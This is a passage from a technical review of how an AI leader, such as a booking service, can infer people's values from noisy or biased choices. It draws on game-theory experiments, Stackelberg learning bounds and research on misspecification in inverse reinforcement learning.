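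Chui and colleagues don't discuss this possibility for the Nash model, but they report the same kind of failure with level-0 rules that always pick the top-scoring action. None of those estimates came within 10% of the truth. With these rules, the likelihood jumps as the candidate value changes, which makes it hard to search. On simulated data, the software often returned a value less likely than the true one. Each estimate in the main test averages 100 fits to slightly different parts of the data, so a few failed searches could ruin it.

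The column for a true value of 80 is probably a better guide to the models themselves. Nash still has the largest error there, twice that of QRE, but the difference between the two cognitive hierarchy models shrinks to 3 percentage points and their confidence intervals overlap. The failures at low values still matter in practice, because an analyst who didn't know the true value might not notice that the search had failed.

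### How random choosers can make inference worse

Adding random choosers to QRE did not improve the estimated values in any column, and it made them far worse at low values. The addition should never worsen the model's best possible fit to the data, since the analyst can always set the share of random choosers to zero.

People who choose at random reveal nothing about what they value, and the analyst can attribute to them any choice that a candidate value doesn't explain. If half the population picks among three actions at random, every action has a probability of at least 17%, however absurd the candidate value. The data therefore count less against a wrong value, so the search for the right one has less to guide it.

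Assuming the wrong random share can also bias the inferred value directly. In the booking example, the person requests 62% of the time at *x* = 0.5. Suppose the service has the right precision but assumes that half of visits are coin tosses. The person must then request 74% of the time on the other visits, which implies a value of $12.29. If the service assumes that 70% of visits are coin tosses, it infers $17.17. Data from other values of *x* could correct this, but only if the service estimates the random share along with the value.

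The cognitive hierarchy model with random level-0 players did better at low values than QRE with a random share, perhaps partly because it gives the analyst less freedom to adjust the number of random choosers. The parameter that sets this number, τ, also determines how many people reason at each higher level and what they expect of others.

### What people reveal without thinking about others

Quantal-linear4 adapts the level-0 rules that Wright and Leyton-Brown used to predict play. It scores each action by its best payoff, its worst payoff, the largest total payoff it could give both players, and the smallest gap it could leave between their payoffs. It applies the logit formula to each of the four sets of scores and takes a weighted average of the results, with some weight on random choice.

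In the example game, someone who considers only the best outcome of each choice is drawn to Choice 1 because it could earn them 100 points. Under the earlier division into goods and payments, that outcome would be worth only 60 points if *v* were 10 instead of 20. Their attraction to Choice 1 is therefore evidence about *v*, even though they never consider what their partner will do.

The fairness rule probably contributes little here. All the games were symmetric, so two players who pick the same action get the same payoff. Every action can therefore lead to an equal outcome, and at the true value the rule favors no action over another.

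Level-0 choices are more informative when each rule uses quantal response. With strict rules, the level-0 person in the booking example requests 42% of the time whether the slot is worth $5 or $500. The weights amount to 25% for the best case, 42% for the worst case and 33% for random choice. Now suppose the person keeps these weights but applies each rule with a precision of 0.5.

| Value of the slot | Request rate |
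|---|---|
| $5 | 37% |
| $7 | 42% |
| $10 | 45% |
| $500 | 47% |

The service can now distinguish a value of $5 from $10, but it still can't distinguish $10 from $500 with any confidence. As with the strict rules, these rates are the same at every *x*. If the slot is worth $10, a service that mistook this person for an ordinary quantal responder would infer $7.27 from visits at *x* = 0.5 and $4.54 from visits at *x* = 0.8.

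According to D'Eon and colleagues, any mixture of such rules either sometimes picks an action that is much worse than another whatever the other player does, or ignores the other player's payoffs. Someone who aims for the largest total payoff, for example, may accept a large loss to themselves. In a model with only quantal response, this choice can only count as carelessness, which lowers the estimated precision for everyone.

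Non-strategic people may be the majority. When the researchers combined the two groups that played unfiltered random games, the cognitive hierarchy estimates implied that 61% to 75% of people were level 0. Under QRE with payoff-sensitive people, the estimated non-strategic share was 42% to 58%. Chui argues that treating all non-strategic people as random discards the information in their choices.

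The analyst doesn't need to know exactly how many players are non-strategic to estimate the value. Chui and colleagues used two methods to estimate a version of QRE with a non-strategic share. One computed the equilibrium from the model, and the other used the observed frequencies of play. When the true value was 20, the first method gave a non-strategic share of 82% and a precision of 0.49, while the second gave 55% and 0.11. Yet the average estimates of the value were 19.9 and 19.6. At all five true values, both methods' average estimates were within 3% of the truth.

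### Predicting how well people will do

An operator may want to infer people's values to predict how a new rule would affect them. Chui and colleagues tested this kind of prediction by fitting each model to 12 of the games and using it to predict participants' average payoff in the other 12. The table shows the error at the lowest and highest true values.

| Model | True value 5 | True value 80 |
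|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1,681% | 30% |
| QRE | 24% | 12% |
| QRE, some people choose at random | 1,296% | 15% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, random level 0 | 586% | 11% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, payoff-sensitive level 0 | 12% | 7% |
| QRE, some people payoff-sensitive | 12% | 8% |
| Everyone payoff-sensitive, nobody strategic | 56% | 18% |

This task requires estimating the value and predicting what people will choose, both accurately. The last model estimated values about as well as QRE in the main test, but predicted payoffs much less accurately when the true value was 5. Even the best models had larger errors here than in the main test, partly because they had only half the games to learn from.

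### What happens without payments

The payments serve as anchor payoffs, and without them an analyst can't separate the value from the precision. Chui and colleagues removed the payments and tried to estimate the value.

| True value | Cognitive hierarchy, payoff-sensitive level 0 | QRE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.8 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 77.9 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 51.0 | 34.0 |
| 80 | 104.1 | 89.9 |

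The previously most accurate model was now wrong by a factor of more than ten when the true value was 5. Chui and colleagues suggest that the problem is milder for QRE, but its estimate of 2.1 for a true value of 20 is also wrong by a factor of almost ten. Every candidate value fits people's choices equally well if the analyst adjusts the precision to match, so those choices can't be why QRE's estimates were closer. The estimates probably depend on where the search started.

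The confidence intervals do not reveal this error. For a true value of 20, the QRE interval runs from 1.9 to 2.2. The narrow interval shows that the software returned nearly the same answer each time, but not that this answer fit the data better than other answers.

### Do the results hold for other games and people?

Chui's thesis reports three more versions of the experiment, with 663 other participants. In two of them, the researchers selected games in which people at neighbouring levels of reasoning would behave differently, which they expected to make behaviour easier to interpret. In one of these two, however, no model differed significantly from the others. The cognitive hierarchy model had errors of 12% to 18% with payoff-sensitive level-0 players and 10% to 19% with random ones.

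Chui offers several possible reasons, including the choice of games and a gap of several months before this group took part. Another is that some games reveal less about the value. If one action gives Δ more units of the good than another, and the observed frequency of each is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true probability, then the error in the inferred value is at most

2ε/(λΔ)

This assumes quantal response with a known precision. In the booking example, Δ is the probability of a grant, *x*. With an ε of 0.05, the error is at most 40 cents at *x* = 0.5 and 25 cents at *x* = 0.8. Chui compared versions of the games with larger and smaller differences in the amount of the good. In the main experiment, the versions with larger differences had the smaller error in 63% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the true value.

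The third extra version used unselected games like those in the main experiment, but showed them to everyone in the same order. QRE with random choosers had an error of only 13% at a true value of 5 in this version, compared with 827% in the main experiment. This is further evidence that the huge errors don't follow from the model alone. Making level-0 players payoff-sensitive still reduced the cognitive hierarchy model's errors, from 8–14% to 5–7%.

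Chui also applied the method to 86 games from an earlier dataset, with 40 to 147 people per game, and found similar errors. This is a useful check with new people and games, although it comes from the same project and adds a hidden value in the same way.

No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have repeated the test with new participants. Virk and colleagues estimate values and noise together without payments, and *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* compares several methods, but both checked their estimates against known values only in simulations. Simulations are an easier test because simulated people can follow the assumed model exactly. When they did so in Chui's simulations, the cognitive hierarchy model recovered their values almost perfectly.

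*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) extends joint estimation to choices made by language models. Its method keeps a range of plausible explanations instead of selecting the single best fit. If the booking service saw a 62% request rate at *x* = 0.5 and thought the precision could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1, this method would give plausible estimates of the value from $9 to $12.

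### From these games to an AI's customers

The researchers set the value of each unit of the good and calculated the total value of each outcome for the participants, to keep arithmetic mistakes out of the data. But a person who books an appointment has to judge both its value and their chance of getting it, and mistakes in either can look like a difference in what they want.

The analysis also assumes that everyone values the good equally. The estimates use thousands of choices to find that one value, whereas a service estimating a particular customer's value may have only a few of that customer's choices. Chui and colleagues leave individual values for future work.

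Both players in these games chose without knowing the other's strategy. If an AI leader announces its strategy and people believe it, they have less need to guess what the AI will do, so the choice between QRE and cognitive hierarchy should matter even less. How level-0 people are modeled could still matter, because someone who looks only at best and worst cases will ignore an announced probability. The experiment had no leader, so both points are inferences from how the models work.

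People also adapt their play to the opponent they think they face, as the lower guesses against a language model suggested. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) cites a similar result, in which people chose lower numbers in a guessing game against graduate students than against undergraduates.

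## Can noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones?

People's mistakes can be evidence about what they value, as well as a source of error. At *x* = 0.5, someone who always best-responds requests the slot on every visit whether it is worth $9 or $900 to them, so the service learns only that it is worth more than $8. A quantal responder with a precision of 0.5 requests it 56% of the time if it is worth $9, 62% if it is worth $10 and 95% if it is worth $20. A service that knows the precision can therefore estimate the value from the request rate, with a standard error of about 83 cents after 100 visits.

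The comparison changes if the service can vary *x* freely. A perfect optimiser who values the slot at $10 switches at *x* = 0.4. The service can try 0.5 and see a request, then try 0.25 and see the person take the credit. If it keeps halving the interval, it can estimate the value to within two cents after ten visits. With the noisy person at *x* = 0.5, the service would need about 680,000 visits to get a standard error of one cent. Noise therefore helps only when the leader can't vary its strategy much, or when there are too many unknowns to search for the switching points.

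### Recovering all of a follower's payoffs

Wu and colleagues study games with many unknowns, in which the leader has *m* actions and the follower has *n*. Suppose first that the leader can see the follower's exact choice probabilities. As in blind inverse game theory, each leader strategy then gives an equation for the difference in expected payoff between any two follower actions, and *n* − 1 of these equations are independent. The follower's behaviour depends on *m*(*n* − 1) payoff differences, so *m* linearly independent leader strategies are enough. The number of strategies needed doesn't depend on *n*, because each extra follower action adds *m* unknowns and one equation per strategy, which makes *m* equations in total.

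The booking service has two actions, granting and refusing, so it needs two strategies. It could grant every request for a while and then refuse every request. The person's log-odds of requesting would be 3 and then −2. Dividing these by the known precision of 0.5 per dollar shows that a granted request is worth $6 more than the credit and a refused one $4 less, so a granted request is worth $10 more than a refused one. The calculation doesn't require the credit's dollar value, because the known precision fixes the scale.

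If the service also offered a place on a waiting list, the same two strategies would reveal how the person values that place compared with the credit. A perfect optimiser would never choose an option that was always second best, so the service would learn only that the option was worth less to them than something else.

In practice a leader sees single choices instead of probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of observations it needs is then proportional to

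*m* log(*mn*/δ) / (ρε²)

- The leader needs a separate sample for each of its *m* strategies.
- The average error in the payoff differences is about ε/λ. Halving ε takes four times as many observations.
- δ is the acceptable probability of missing that accuracy. With ten actions on each side, lowering it from 5% to 1% takes only 21% more observations.
- ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest response to the strategies the leader uses. It can't exceed 1/*n*, so the number of follower actions matters after all.

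*Actions Speak What You Want* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2023) extends this kind of learning to games with many steps, including games in which the follower plans ahead. It also assumes that the follower responds quantally.

### Why perfect followers can be harder to learn about

A perfect follower's responses divide the leader's possible strategies into regions, one for each follower action that is ever best. In *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala find a boundary by taking two strategies that draw different responses and repeatedly halving the line between them, as the booking service did with *x*. Finding the regions is harder, because if one of them is tiny, a leader that tries strategies at random may need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with *m* and with the number of digits in the payoffs.

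Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, search the corners of the possible regions instead. This removes the exponential dependence on the number of digits, but there can still be exponentially many corners to check. They prove that no method can avoid this in the worst case. In their example, the follower has an action that is either never best or best only very close to one of many corners, and each attempt can rule out only one corner. A leader with 20 actions might have to check 184,756 corners, and one with 40 actions about 138 billion.

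*The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which Peng and colleagues' algorithm fails, or takes exponentially long because the leader's randomly chosen probabilities have too many digits. The paper's own algorithm fixes both problems, but the number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with either *m* or *n*.

*Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023) describes a similar "curse of expertise" for a leader trying to learn its own rewards. If the follower always best-responds, the leader never sees what would have happened after any other response. In a game described by *d* numbers, the leader may need on the order of (1/ε)^((*d* − 2)/2) rounds to bring its average loss down to ε. If *d* is 12 and ε is 0.1, that is 100,000 rounds.

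Perfect followers are easier to learn about in some games than in these worst cases. In security games, an attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well the defender protects that target. Peng and colleagues show that the defender can then find its best strategy with a number of samples that grows roughly as *n*³ times the number of digits.

The bounds also apply to different tasks. Peng and colleagues count the samples needed to find the leader's best strategy against a perfect follower, while Wu and colleagues count those needed to estimate a noisy follower's payoffs to a given average accuracy. A leader can use estimated payoffs to find a nearly optimal strategy against a perfect follower only if each follower action is clearly the best response to some leader strategy. In Peng and colleagues' example, the hidden action is barely better than the others even when it is the best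 response, so a leader would need extremely accurate estimates to find it.

### How much noise is best?

On Wu and colleagues' payoff scale, the logit formula gives every action a probability of at least e^(−λ)/*n*, so 1/ρ can be as large as *n*e^λ. The factor e^λ is 55 when λ is 4 and 8.9 million when λ is 16. As the precision λ rises, learning can therefore become exponentially hard again, as it is with perfect followers. Very low precision is also a problem, because the error in the inferred payoffs is proportional to 1/λ.

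Both effects appear in the booking example if the service keeps *x* at 0.5 and knows the precision.

| Precision | How often the person takes the credit | Visits for a standard error of 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 6,800 |
| 2 | 12% | 950 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 88,000 |

At a precision of 0.1, the choices are so close to coin tosses that the value hardly affects them. At a precision of 10, the person takes the credit only about once in 22,000 visits, so informative mistakes are very rare. If the service moved *x* to 0.4, 25 visits would be enough, but choosing that *x* would require knowing roughly where the switching point was.

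Wu and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated games, mostly with ten actions per player, and varied λ from 0.5 to 16. Errors shrank more slowly when λ was low, and varied more between games in the early rounds when λ was high. They also tried a version for more precise followers. When nearly all the responses to a strategy are the same, this version mixes that strategy equally with a random one, in the hope of giving the follower a closer decision. This helped at first, but errors grew again as λ rose further.

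Another test compared ten leader strategies with hundreds or thousands of randomly chosen ones, keeping the total number of observations fixed. The ten gave much smaller errors. They were pure strategies, in which the leader plays one action with certainty, whereas random mixtures of ten actions tend to resemble one another. With pure strategies, the follower also doesn't have to estimate the leader's probabilities, which would remove one source of belief error with real people.

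Wu and colleagues had no access to suitable human data, so they simulated all of their followers. They used ten million responses per game to test the effect of game size.

### Learning from three patrol schedules

A leader who knows the form of the follower's payoffs needs fewer strategies to learn them. In *Three Strategies to Success*, Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016) consider a defender who protects each of *n* targets with some probability. They assume that an attacker's payoff from a target is linear in that probability, so each target has an unknown slope and intercept. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't affect the attacker's choices, which leaves 2*n* − 1 unknowns. Each patrol strategy gives *n* − 1 equations, so two strategies fall one equation short and three are enough.

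The defender doesn't have to know the attacker's precision, λ, because the method estimates each payoff multiplied by λ, and this product is enough to predict attacks. But the defender can't infer from the product how much the attacker has at stake.

The three strategies must differ enough, and every target must have a reasonable chance of being attacked. In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, 2,000 attacks per strategy were enough to predict the probability of each attack to within about two percentage points. Haghtalab and colleagues consider this realistic for wildlife protection, since rangers in some areas find more than a thousand snares a year. But rangers record which patrols took place, not the probabilities behind them, so an analyst has to decide which patrols belong to the same strategy.

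They also used data from two experiments in which people played the attacker. Each of the 30 games had five defender strategies and 30 to 50 attacks. In 26 of the 30 games, learning from the three most different strategies predicted the attacks better than learning from the three least different. This supports their advice on choosing strategies, although there were too few data for a statistical test. The result can't show whether the inferred payoffs were right, because nobody knew the attackers' true payoffs.

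### Biases that reveal what someone wants

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked in *Human irrationality* whether systematic biases can be informative too. They simulated people who were, for example, too optimistic, too shortsighted or convinced that they could control chance events. An observer who knew the exact bias tried to infer each person's reward function from their actions. For seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, including noisy choice, the observer could infer rewards more accurately from a person with some degree of that irrationality than from a perfect planner.

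In one example, a driver has to merge into another lane. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars, however much they care about speed. One who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same unless they care a lot about speed, in which case they overtake by going off the road. There were four possible reward functions, so an observer who ignored the driving would give the true one a probability of 25%. After watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, the observer still typically gave it 25%. This rose to 44% for five steps and 50% for three. Like random noise, short planning helps the observer because it makes behaviour vary more with what the person wants, although short planning is not itself random.

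Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act shortsightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. They also prove that in some decisions a perfect planner's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a noisy chooser's exact choice probabilities identify it completely. The booking example at *x* = 0.5 is one such decision if the service already knows that the slot is worth more than $8.

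These gains depend on the observer knowing the bias. When the observer treated biased people as merely noisy, inference could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. In a grid world, a shortsighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one further away. An observer who thinks the person considered both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better.

Something similar can happen in the booking example. Suppose the service starts by assigning equal probability to values of $8, $10 and $12, then receives 88 requests in 100 visits at *x* = 0.8. With the correct precision of 0.5, it raises the probability of $10 from 33% to 93%. If it assumes a precision of 1, it assigns almost all the probability to $8 and less than one in 200,000 to $10. It would have been much closer to the truth if it had ignored the visits.

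But a roughly correct model may be good enough. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. An observer who mistook one form of shortsightedness for another also did better.

### Choosing the most informative offer

Chen and colleagues have the leader choose the action with the most Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the likelihood of the responses changes with the unknown values. For one visit in the booking example, it is

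(λ*x*)² × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a request. The standard error after *N* visits is about 1 divided by the square root of *N* times this quantity.

| *x* | Request rate | Standard error after 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | $1.38 |
| 0.5 | 62% | $0.83 |
| 0.67 | 79% | $0.74 |
| 0.8 | 88% | $0.77 |
| 1 | 95% | $0.94 |

A higher *x* makes the slot's value matter more to the decision, but it also pushes the request rate towards 100%, where few choices are informative. The best compromise is about 0.67. The service can't calculate this in advance because it depends on the slot's value, so it uses its current estimate and recalculates after each visit. With several unknowns, the leader must decide which kind of uncertainty matters most. One of the three options Chen and colleagues consider is to reduce uncertainty about the combination of unknowns the leader knows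 least about.

They prove that the estimates approach the true values with more rounds. In 50 simulated runs of 20 rounds with three unknowns, the estimates varied less than when the leader acted at random. They then ran 300 simulations of 100 rounds in which the leader also cared about its own costs. A leader that sometimes gave up immediate gains to learn more got closer to its best action in the early rounds. A leader that never gave up immediate gains caught up later, because it had learned enough from its ordinary actions.

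The method takes λ as given, and a wrong λ is especially hard to notice here. If the booking service assumes a precision of 1, it will gradually settle on an *x* of about 0.57 and a value of about $8.48. Further visits at that setting will fit the estimate. Visits at *x* = 0.3 would imply a value of $11.67 and so reveal the problem, but the method avoids them because they seem less informative. A service could guard against this by reserving some visits for other settings.

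### When mistakes don't depend on their cost

The guarantees for learning from noisy followers all assume quantal response, and those of Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also assume a known precision. If the service grants every request and then refuses every request, but assumes a precision of 1 when the true precision is 0.5, it infers that the slot is worth $5. With the same wrong precision at *x* = 0.5, it infers $9, because the known value of the credit limits the error.

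Noise is informative only if people make mistakes less often when more is at stake. Suppose someone best-responds on 90% of visits and tosses a coin on the rest. They request the slot on 95% of visits when the service always grants requests and on 5% when it always refuses. A service that assumes a precision of 0.5 will infer that they value the slot at $11.78. It will infer the same value for anyone who chooses this way and values the slot at more than $4, because they make mistakes equally often whatever the stakes.

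The service can't detect this error from the two strategies alone, because any pair of request rates between 0% and 100% fits quantal response perfectly. The same is true whenever a leader uses only the minimum of *m* strategies. A third strategy, such as *x* = 0.5, would reveal the error, because the fitted model predicts a request rate of 50% there but this person requests 95% of the time.

Followers may also deliberately mislead a leader that learns from their responses, a problem Birmpas, Gan and colleagues study in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. In the booking example, a person could imitate a quantal responder with a different value, and no choice of *x* would distinguish the two.

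Some evidence suggests that real mistakes carry information about values. In the experiment by Chui and colleagues, quantal response equilibrium recovered the hidden value more accurately than near-perfect best response. However, the researchers had known payments to fix the scale and thousands of choices from which to infer a single number.

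## How accurate must the model of the person be?

In the booking example, assuming a precision of 1 instead of 0.5 changed the inferred value by a dollar at *x* = 0.5, which might be tolerable. It is less clear whether a small error in the model always causes only a small error in the inferred values. Two groups of researchers have studied this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### A nearly correct model with a very wrong answer

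*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures the error in the inferred values by its square, so an estimate of $9 for a $10 slot has an error of 1. It measures the error in the model by relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which was used earlier to measure mental effort. Here it compares how often the person takes each action with how often the model, given the person's true values, predicts they will. At *x* = 0.5, the person requests 62% of the time, while a model with a precision of 1 and the correct value of $10 predicts 73%, so the divergence is 0.028.

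One negative result applies when actions are continuous, such as the setting of a dial. For any model of human behaviour and any set of observed actions, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every situation and for every possible reward, but whose inferred values have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In one example, a person picks any number from 0 to 1. Low numbers earn the highest reward if an unknown quantity θ is near 0, and high numbers do if it is near 1. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more drawn to a tiny range of numbers around 1 than the observer's model predicts, so the true θ could be close to 0.

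The quirk barely affects the divergence because the range is so narrow. At a divergence of 0.01, the person would pick a number in that range about once in 2,000 choices. The observed action has the highest probability density of any, but it is very untypical of the person. Hong and colleagues consider such a failure unlikely in practice, since the quirk has to be exactly where the observations fall. With only two options, as in the booking example, this kind of quirk can't occur at a small divergence, because the real and predicted request rates must be similar.

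### When a better model guarantees better values

Their positive result is a bound:

expected squared error ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence

The divergence is now an average over the situations the person encounters. The number *c* comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the unknown value, the curve must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least *c*.

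With unlimited data, no model can fit better than the true one, so the assumed model's fit at the true value is worse than its best fit by at most the divergence. If the best-fitting value is a distance *d* from the true value, the curvature makes this gap in fit at least *cd*²/2. So *cd*²/2 can't exceed the divergence, which gives the bound. This argument needs the condition only for the assumed model, although Hong and colleagues require it of the person's behaviour too.

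The condition fails if raising a reward can make an action less attractive and then more attractive again. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. It is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The booking example has no such reversals. Its curvature is the Fisher information from the previous section, (λ*x*)² × *p*(1 − *p*), calculated with the assumed precision. It is always positive, but it approaches zero as the candidate value rises and the predicted request rate *p* nears 100%. So *c* depends on which values the service considers. The table assumes a precision of 1 at *x* = 0.5.

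| Values considered | *c* | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| $8 to $12 | 0.026 | $1.46 |
| $5 to $15 | 0.0071 | $2.80 |
| $0 to $20 | 0.00062 | $9.52 |
| $0 to $40 | 0.00000003 | $1,410 |

The actual error is $1 in every row. The bound in the last row is useless because it allows an error far larger than the range.

A small *c* can also reflect a real danger: when the slot's value hardly affects the decision, a tiny error in predicting behaviour becomes a large error in the inferred value. Suppose the person has the correct precision but slightly favours the request button, which raises their log-odds of pressing it by 0.1. The service infers $10.40 at *x* = 0.5 but $14 at *x* = 0.05, even though the divergence at 0.05 is only about half as large.

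The service can't calculate the divergence, because doing so requires knowing the true value. If it assumes a precision of 1 and infers $9, its model fits the 62% request rate perfectly.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be extremely loose. One of their test environments has five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, so each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 2%. If the person's discount factor is really 0.97, the bound is 500, even though a model that picked among the five actions at random could never have a divergence above ln 5, or about 1.6.

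Their simulations were more encouraging than the bounds. Simulated people moved around a grid containing a goal, a less valuable stopping point and lava, and 30% of their moves went astray. Some underestimated this risk and others were shortsighted. The error in the inferred value of the goal rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

One test used human data from Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled flights and used it to stand in for the real person. They inferred the pad's location using models that mixed the imitation with a near-optimal pilot. The error shrank as the imitation's share of the mix grew.

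This mixing moves every part of the model towards the truth at once, whereas analysts usually correct one mistake at a time. In the booking example, suppose the person thinks their chance is 60% when *x* is 0.5. A service that assumes correct beliefs and a precision of 1 infers the correct value, $10, because its two mistakes cancel. If it corrects only the precision, it infers $12.

### Which mistakes leave preferences intact?

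In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) judge an inferred reward by whether it leads to the right decisions, not by its numerical distance from the true reward. They compare policies, which are rules for acting in every situation. The inferred reward must rank all policies as the true reward does to meet a strict standard, or identify the same best policies to meet a weaker one.

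They study three models of behaviour. Under optimality, people always take a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, people respond quantally now, but value each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. Under entropy maximisation, people want reward but also put some weight on keeping their behaviour random, so they may often take an action that isn't the best. The last two models are the same for a single decision, like the booking example, but can differ over many steps.

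The table shows how the person may differ from each model without harming the result, given unlimited data.

| Assumed model | All policies still ranked correctly | Best policies still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | No departure allowed | No departure allowed |
| Boltzmann rationality | Different precision | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely |
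| Entropy maximisation | Different weight on randomness | No simple description |

Assuming that the person is optimal can't guarantee the correct full ranking, even when the assumption is true, because different rewards can share the same best policies. Assuming Boltzmann rationality tolerates error much better. If someone requests the $10 slot 95% of the time at *x* = 0.5, however much is at stake, the service would infer a value of about $19.80. That figure is wrong, but the service would still correctly conclude that the person is better off requesting at that *x*.

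None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities (the chances that an action leads to each outcome). The 2023 paper left open whether a slight error in either would do only slight harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an error in either, however small, can leave the inferred reward about as far from the truth as an unrelated reward would be. The distance used is 0 if two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

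A person who discounts the future might value a dollar tomorrow at 90 cents today. If an option paid them $900 more today and $1,000 less tomorrow, it would appeal to them just as much, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether their reward includes this pair of changes. An analyst who assumes a value of 91 cents would count the pair as a $10 loss. If the sums were a hundred times larger, the analyst would count a $1,000 loss, which could outweigh everything else in the decision.

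In the booking example, *x* is a transition probability. Suppose the service no longer assumes that a refusal is worth nothing. One person values a granted request at $10 and a refused one at zero, while another values them at −$190 and $200. At *x* = 0.5, the two behave the same because a request is worth an average of $5 to each, so confusing them does no harm. At *x* = 0.51, a request is worth $5.10 to the first person but only $1.10 to the second, who would therefore prefer the $4 credit. A disagreement of one percentage point about *x* is enough to make the confusion matter.

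The 2024 paper also considers small errors of any kind in predicted behaviour. No model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a good result, because people with opposite preferences may act almost identically. Someone who values the slot at 10 cents and the credit at 4 cents requests 50.1% of the time at *x* = 0.5, and someone with the reverse values requests 49.9% of the time. Excluding people with such weak preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can be large without affecting any choice, for example if both people also receive $100 whatever they do.

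### Why the two analyses disagree

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance. By that measure, the two people with opposite preferences are nearly identical, and values of $100 and $40 are very different from $10 and $4, although both pairs lead to the same decision at every *x*. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data often lack, and leave log-concavity mostly unexamined.

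These are fair criticisms, but much of the disagreement comes from how many reward functions each analysis allows. The tests by Hong and colleagues have only one unknown number, so the rewards cannot include enormous amounts that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, and a single bad case breaks a guarantee. They acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the analyst can rule out the reward functions that cause the problems. For instance, if only one event has any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best.

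A booking service that knows the credit is worth $4, and can safely assume a refusal is worth nothing, is closer to the case Hong and colleagues study. Skalse and Abate's concerns apply more to a system that learns an unrestricted reward for many situations. But restricting the possible rewards risks excluding the true one. In the simulated three-player games of *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), assumptions about likely rewards that were too narrow or too loose led to poor estimates. With almost no assumptions, the estimates of players' own rewards were no better than guesses.

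### Can a system learn people's biases from data?

A system could try to learn a model of behaviour instead of assuming one, but Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result means that it can't do so from behaviour alone. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) therefore assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The system must also either know what the person wants in some of the tasks or assume that the person is close to optimal.

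They tested this on simulated people moving around grids. Some planned optimally, and others were shortsighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or wrong about risks. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, and the researchers then worked backwards through it to infer rewards. The table averages their results over six kinds of people, each with and without noisy choice. Each score is the share of the maximum reward that an agent would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

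| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns biases, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns biases, starting from near-optimality | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning model, nothing learned | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning people's biases helped far less than using an approximate network instead of an exact planner hurt. Their figures support this only for people who chose without noise. When people chose noisily, both learning methods did much better than the exact planner.

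Starting from the assumption that people are near-optimal was essential. When the network learned biases and rewards together without this assumption, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version was the best at predicting what people would do in new grids, so an analyst who chose a method by its predictions would have picked almost the worst one for inferring values. For optimal people, it predicted 72% of actions, while the exact planner predicted only 26% but recovered a reward worth 98% of the maximum.

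In the more recent *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid modelling behaviour at all. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. They prove that, with enough examples, the network infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows. It also comes close to the highest possible score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues.

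The guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in training and in use. A booking service could collect examples by paying testers a known sum for every slot they get, but its customers might choose less carefully than paid testers. Training also can't recover information that the behaviour doesn't contain. If everyone best-responds at *x* = 0.5, a request shows only that the person's value is above $8. A network trained to minimise squared error would then output the average of the testers' values above $8 for every customer who made a request.

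### Estimators that tolerate imperfect equilibria

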